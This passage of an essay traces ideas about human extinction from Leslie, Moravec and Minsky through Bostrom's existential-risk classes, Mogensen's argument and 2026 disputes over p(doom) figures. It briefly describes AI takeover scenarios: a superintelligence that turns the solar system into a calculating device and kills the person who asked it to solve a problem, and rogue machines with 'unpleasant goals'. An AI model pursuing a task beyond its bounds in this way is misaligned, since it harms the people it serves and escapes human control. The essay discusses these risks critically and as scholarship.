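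His essay is less bleak about people than the line from *Mind Children* suggests. Robots would do all productive work, and humans would vote themselves an income from taxes on robot companies. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Laws built into the companies would keep them from wanting to cheat. Moravec admitted that an accident, an unintended interaction or human malice might occasionally produce a rogue machine "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", which he wanted the law-abiding companies to suppress together. Humans who wanted to turn themselves into machines without limit would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Biological humanity would therefore survive, at least at first, but the future beyond Earth would belong to its successors.

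Minsky expected people to become the machines. He thought we would replace worn-out parts of the body and then of the brain until nothing biological remained, reproducing just enough of what each part does to preserve its effects on the others. He wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He didn't think it made much sense to ask whether machines would replace us, because the question divides the world into "us" and "them".

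Leslie replied that the claim that computers could be happier than we are might rest on bad philosophy. It assumes that computers could be happy at all, but he argued that it is far from clear that they would ever be truly conscious, however smart they were. Without consciousness, they could not have lives worth living, and replacing humanity with them could leave a world full of intelligent activity in which nothing was good or bad for anybody.

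Minsky had already dismissed objections of this kind. He complained that philosophers write whole books to prove that machines can never feel or understand, but in each proof they assume there is "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought that human thinking depends on having many methods and switching when one fails. If you saw a machine do that, he said, you would certainly think it was conscious. Moravec similarly attributed a kind of consciousness to a robot that simulates its actions in advance and changes its plans if the simulated results are bad.

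This argument works better against somebody who claims to know that machines can't be conscious than against Leslie, who said only that it was unclear. What we would think about a flexible machine doesn't settle whether it has any experiences. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in summarizing the case for machine successors, includes a better argument for Minsky's side, that we would have the same evidence that an intelligent machine was conscious as we have for any mind other than our own. But with other people we have a little more evidence than their behaviour, because they have brains like ours, and each of us knows that one such brain is conscious. A computer program lacks that similarity, though a machine made by copying a brain part by part, as Minsky imagined, would have more of it.

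Leslie could object to replacing people with machines without settling whether the machines would be conscious. If people replaced themselves and were wrong about consciousness, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whereas if they waited they could still change their minds. His objection does depend on the doubt, though. If we knew that the machines were conscious and happy, a galaxy full of them could be a very good outcome by the standard of lives worth living. Reilly's summary of the long future Leslie hoped for allows for this, since it has either humans or "conscious entities" of their devising colonising space.

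### Why prolong human history?

Leslie counted some philosophical doctrines as dangers, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Such doctrines can remove people's reasons for preventing extinction, or give them a reason to cause it.

Negative utilitarianism does the second. It holds that what matters is reducing suffering, and its strictest form gives no weight to happiness. A world without people contains no human suffering, so a painless end to humanity would be better than any future that contained even one unhappy person. Reilly mentions ethicists who argue this way. Schopenhauerian pessimism, named after the nineteenth-century German philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion by holding that life is so full of suffering that it would be better not to exist.

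On more moderate theories, merely possible people have no right to be born, so they are not wronged if nobody is born after 2100. According to Reilly, Leslie particularly attacked John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the most influential work of political philosophy of its time. Rawls's principle of fairness covers how to treat people, but it doesn't imply that a large population is better than a small one, or even better than none.

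Extinction can still be bad under these theories, because most of the disasters Leslie listed would kill billions of people who already exist. Rawls could easily have condemned a nuclear war. The disagreement with Leslie matters most when nobody dies early, for example if people stop having children or machines gradually replace them. A philosopher who considers only actual people may find nothing to object to in these cases, but Leslie thought such an outcome would be terrible.

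Reilly describes Leslie's ethics as utilitarian and objective. On such a view, good lives are worth having whether or not anyone has a right to them. This fits Leslie's older idea that perhaps the world exists because it ought to. If the goodness of a world can be a reason for it to exist before there is anybody in it, then the goodness of future lives can be a reason for us to make them possible. Reilly adds that Leslie himself saw a link between whether we should bring about future societies that may fall short of bliss and the old religious puzzle of why a good God would make a world with flaws in it.

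Another argument for Leslie's side doesn't require his metaphysics. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. That child is merely possible too, and has no rights before it exists. If its future suffering counts against creating it, one needs to explain why another child's future happiness doesn't count in favor of creating that child. Many philosophers accept this asymmetry, partly because rejecting it seems to imply that couples do something wrong by remaining childless. Leslie's duty is easier to accept if it belongs to humanity collectively, since it then doesn't require any particular person to have children.

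The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö agreed with the book's main thrust, but in *Doom soon?* (1997) he found the doomsday argument unconvincing and complained that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion. This is Derek Parfit's name for a result in population ethics that most people find very hard to believe. Suppose that the value of a future is the total wellbeing of everyone in it. Ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 units each, give a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, give two trillion, so the second future is better. However good the first future is, a large enough number of lives barely worth living will always have a greater total.

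Leslie's basic duty doesn't commit him to the repugnant conclusion. He needs only the claim that a future of good lives is better than no future, whereas the repugnant conclusion compares two futures that both contain people. One could accept Leslie's claim and avoid the conclusion by holding, for example, that each additional life adds less value as the number of lives grows.

In 2010, Leslie still held that humanity should do more than survive, and that we should make its chances of colonising the galaxy as high as possible. If additional lives add less and less value, a galactic humanity of many trillions may be only slightly better than a few hundred billion people on Earth, so there is much less reason to aim for it. If every life worth living adds its full value, the reason to colonise the galaxy is extremely strong, but Leslie then has to explain why two trillion barely tolerable lives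 would not be better than ten billion excellent ones.

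## What Bostrom and later writers took from Leslie

In August 1998, someone on an internet mailing list recommended *The End of the World* to anyone who wanted to be frightened. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, also thought the doomsday argument mattered, and called it probably "the most important thing that has happened in philosophy for a long time". Over the next four years he defended the argument and then came to doubt it. The paper he wrote in that period that founded the study of existential risk did not rely on the argument.

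Another subscriber suggested that if people lived far longer and had fewer children, we could be halfway through all human births and still have billions of years to go. Bostrom answered that one should arguably count observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. If the next 100 billion people each live for 10,000 years, a birth today falls near the middle of all births, but a moment of life today still falls within about the first 1% of all the moments that humans live through.

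Bostrom reviewed the literature on the doomsday argument and then, in *The doomsday argument is alive and kicking* (1999), rejected five objections by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver. He concluded that somebody still had to find out what, if anything, was wrong with the argument, though he didn't conclude that it was sound.

### How he came to doubt it

The self-sampling assumption's stranger consequences seem to have changed Bostrom's assessment. His annotated *Preprint archive* describes a 2001 paper in which he showed that the assumption appears to permit backward causation and psychic powers. In one case, Adam and Eve are the only humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave.

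Suppose the chance of such a deer is ordinarily 1 in 1,000. If it comes, Adam is one of two humans who ever live, and if it doesn't, he is one of perhaps two billion. The self-sampling assumption therefore multiplies the odds of the deer by a billion, from 1:999 to about 1,000,000:1, so Adam can simply wait for it to arrive. The reasoning is the same as in the doomsday argument, with the deer in place of early extinction, but the conclusion is much harder to believe.

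Olum took a similar case as a reason to reject the doomsday argument outright. Bostrom instead revised the rule in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), applying it to observer-moments and allowing different observer-moments to use different reference classes. Adam can then leave his remote descendants out of his class, and the deer is as unlikely as ever. But you don't have to include people who live a million years from now in your class either, so Bostrom called the doomsday argument inconclusive. In a 2008 article, also called *The Doomsday Argument*, he still wrote that nobody had identified a "simple or trivial flaw" in the argument.

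### From extinction to existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined his subject more broadly than Leslie had. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four classes, in which "posthuman" refers to people, or their successors, whom technology has given much greater abilities and longer lives:

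| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war, misuse of nanotechnology, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | Humans survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world realises only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Flawed superintelligence, a global tyranny |
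| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Evolution away from our values, conquest by extraterrestrials |

On this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential disaster if it survived for millions of years with today's technology, but not if it gave way to admirable successors. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Émile Torres (2026), who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of our species and "final extinction" for a disappearance that also leaves no worthy successors. Leslie's world of unconscious computers would be final extinction. It would certainly count as a loss of potential, though it might not count as the annihilation of intelligent life.

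Bostrom calls Leslie's book "excellent" in a footnote and refers readers to its first two chapters for more detail on several of the bangs. He also cites it on the world's plutonium, past mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction. But he left supernovae, supervolcanoes, pollution and falling fertility off his list as too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He cites other writers, not Leslie, on the danger from superintelligence, so any resemblance there is weaker evidence of influence.

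Leslie and Bostrom described different dangers from computers. Leslie worried mainly that people would choose computers as their successors. Bostrom's example doesn't require anyone to want humanity replaced. Somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked this danger fourth among the bangs, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody shuts down, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He also ranked flawed superintelligence second among the shrieks. Even so, he wanted superintelligence early, because we would have to face its dangers at some point and it could help with the others.

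According to the same paper, applying the doomsday argument to our actual situation "would be a mistake". But Bostrom still followed Leslie in combining a survey of particular dangers with more general reasoning about our place in the universe. For the general reasoning, he used the absence of visible extraterrestrials and his own simulation argument. He concluded, as a subjective opinion, that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%.

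### What happened to the 30%

Leslie's estimate of the risk of human extinction spread more widely than his reasoning. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, cited it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a widely discussed essay for *Wired*. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because its products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He reported that Leslie had put the risk of extinction at "at least 30 percent", but left out Leslie's time frame of five centuries. In a note, he added that the probability is substantially higher if we accept the doomsday argument.

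Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gave the same figure but said that Leslie had based it partly on the doomsday argument. This agrees with what Leslie told Smith privately. A reader who followed Joy's note instead would apply the argument to a number that already included it. If this second adjustment multiplied the odds by ten, for example, it would raise 30% to 81%.

Bostrom counted Leslie's book among only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in recent years. The other books were by the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought our chances of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even, and the legal scholar Richard Posner, who called the risk "significant" without giving a number. The paper was Bostrom's own. When he described it, he applied his 25% figure to "this century", but the original sentence in the paper has no deadline.

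Bostrom warned that publication bias might explain why all four estimates were so alarming, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. A further problem is that he used Leslie's figure as evidence that researchers agreed about the danger, although he rejected part of the reasoning behind it. Without the doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate would presumably have been closer to the 5% he started from in his newspaper article.

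The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord lists Leslie's book among the key works in *The Precipice* (2020) and credits it with widening the discussion from nuclear war to all risks of human extinction. The history *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* dates existential risk studies as a unified field to the early 2000s and traces it to a transhumanist outlook, which makes Leslie a precursor. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* introduces the historian's work using definitions of existential risk from Bostrom and Ord. This suggests that later researchers kept Leslie's survey of extinction risks, under a broader definition, and mostly dropped the doomsday argument.

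### A second doomsday argument

An exception is *Doomsday rings twice*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who replaced birth rank with importance. Your importance is the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to you would make to the total value of human history. Mogensen took one of his premises partly from Leslie, who had called the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" and thought that if humanity got through it, we would have an excellent chance of lasting many millennia. If Leslie was right, people alive now may be able to affect whether humanity has a long future, and nobody born later will be able to make as much difference.

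Suppose a short human history contains 100 billion people and a long one 100 trillion. In either case, 10 billion live through the dangerous period, and only they are this important. They are 10% of everybody in the short history but 0.01% in the long one. A random human is therefore 1,000 times more likely to be this important if history is short, which raises the probability of a short history from a prior of 5% to 98%.

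Mogensen says that very few people are persuaded by the original argument, and he thinks they are right. He isn't convinced by Bostrom's complaint about reference classes, since any reasoning from frequencies requires a choice of class. His own objection starts from something you know before you learn your birth rank, which is that you are here now, at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever history is true. This favours the short history by a factor of 1,000, and the self-indication assumption cancels it. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because being at such a place and time already implies that you come before all the extra people in the long history. But "I am here now" doesn't imply that you are important, so he counts your importance as fresh evidence:

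| Step | Short history : long history |
|---|---|
| Prior odds | 5 : 95 |
| You exist (self-indication assumption) | 5 : 95,000 |
| You are here now | 5 : 95 |
| You learn your birth rank | 5 : 95 |
| You learn how important you are | 5,000 : 95 |

The last step of Mogensen's argument looks doubtful on his own numbers. If your place and time have an occupant in both histories, you must be among the first 100 billion people. Of those, 10 billion are important whether history is short or long. You had a 10% chance of being important either way, so learning that you are shouldn't change the odds that history is short. Mogensen's reason for ignoring birth rank seems to apply to importance too.

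Even if the argument works, he sees an alternative to expecting an early end. Perhaps we are not important, because nothing you or I could do would make any real difference to the risk. He leans towards this answer, and he isn't sure whether preventing extinction would then still deserve high priority. If it didn't, that would be awkward for Leslie, who wanted the argument to spur people into action.

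### Probabilities of doom in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. People in the industry call such an estimate p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. His examples range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

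Leslie's 30% estimate covered every danger over five centuries. If the risk were constant, that would be about 0.7% per decade, so Hubinger's figure for AI alone is at least 14 times as high. The doomsday argument doesn't explain the gap, since these estimates are judgements about one technology and, like the 5% "guesstimate" Leslie started with, don't depend on anybody's birth rank.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. No one has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and doubts that pooling hunches helps. In a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts, answers for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly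 every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. Both criticisms also apply to Leslie's 5%. He could use Bayes' rule to revise that number, but not to check whether it was a good estimate in the first place.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that people normally test a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work for a forecast that everybody will die. He prefers a project that uses AI forecasters to predict smaller disasters too, such as ones that kill a thousand people. People can check those predictions and might learn something about the larger risks from the results. The project's forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

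A defender can reply that decisions about unprecedented dangers must rest on somebody's judgement. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom used the example of the first atomic bomb, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but given what they knew then, the test carried a risk, and they had to act on their best estimate of it. Even Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing beliefs and updating them.

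That leaves open how to talk about these probabilities in public. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, has some sympathy with both sides. Among AI researchers, "20%" may mean little more than "unlikely but far from impossible". But most people know probabilities from weather forecasts and surgery, and they assume that an expert has calculated the number. You would be angry if a financial adviser told you that you had a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted it was a guess.

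The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the risk seriously without giving a figure of his own. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. But he points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. His calculation doesn't depend on whether p(doom) is 5% or 50%, but it does require an estimate of how much a given piece of work would reduce the risk, and nobody has a record of past cases to base that estimate on either.
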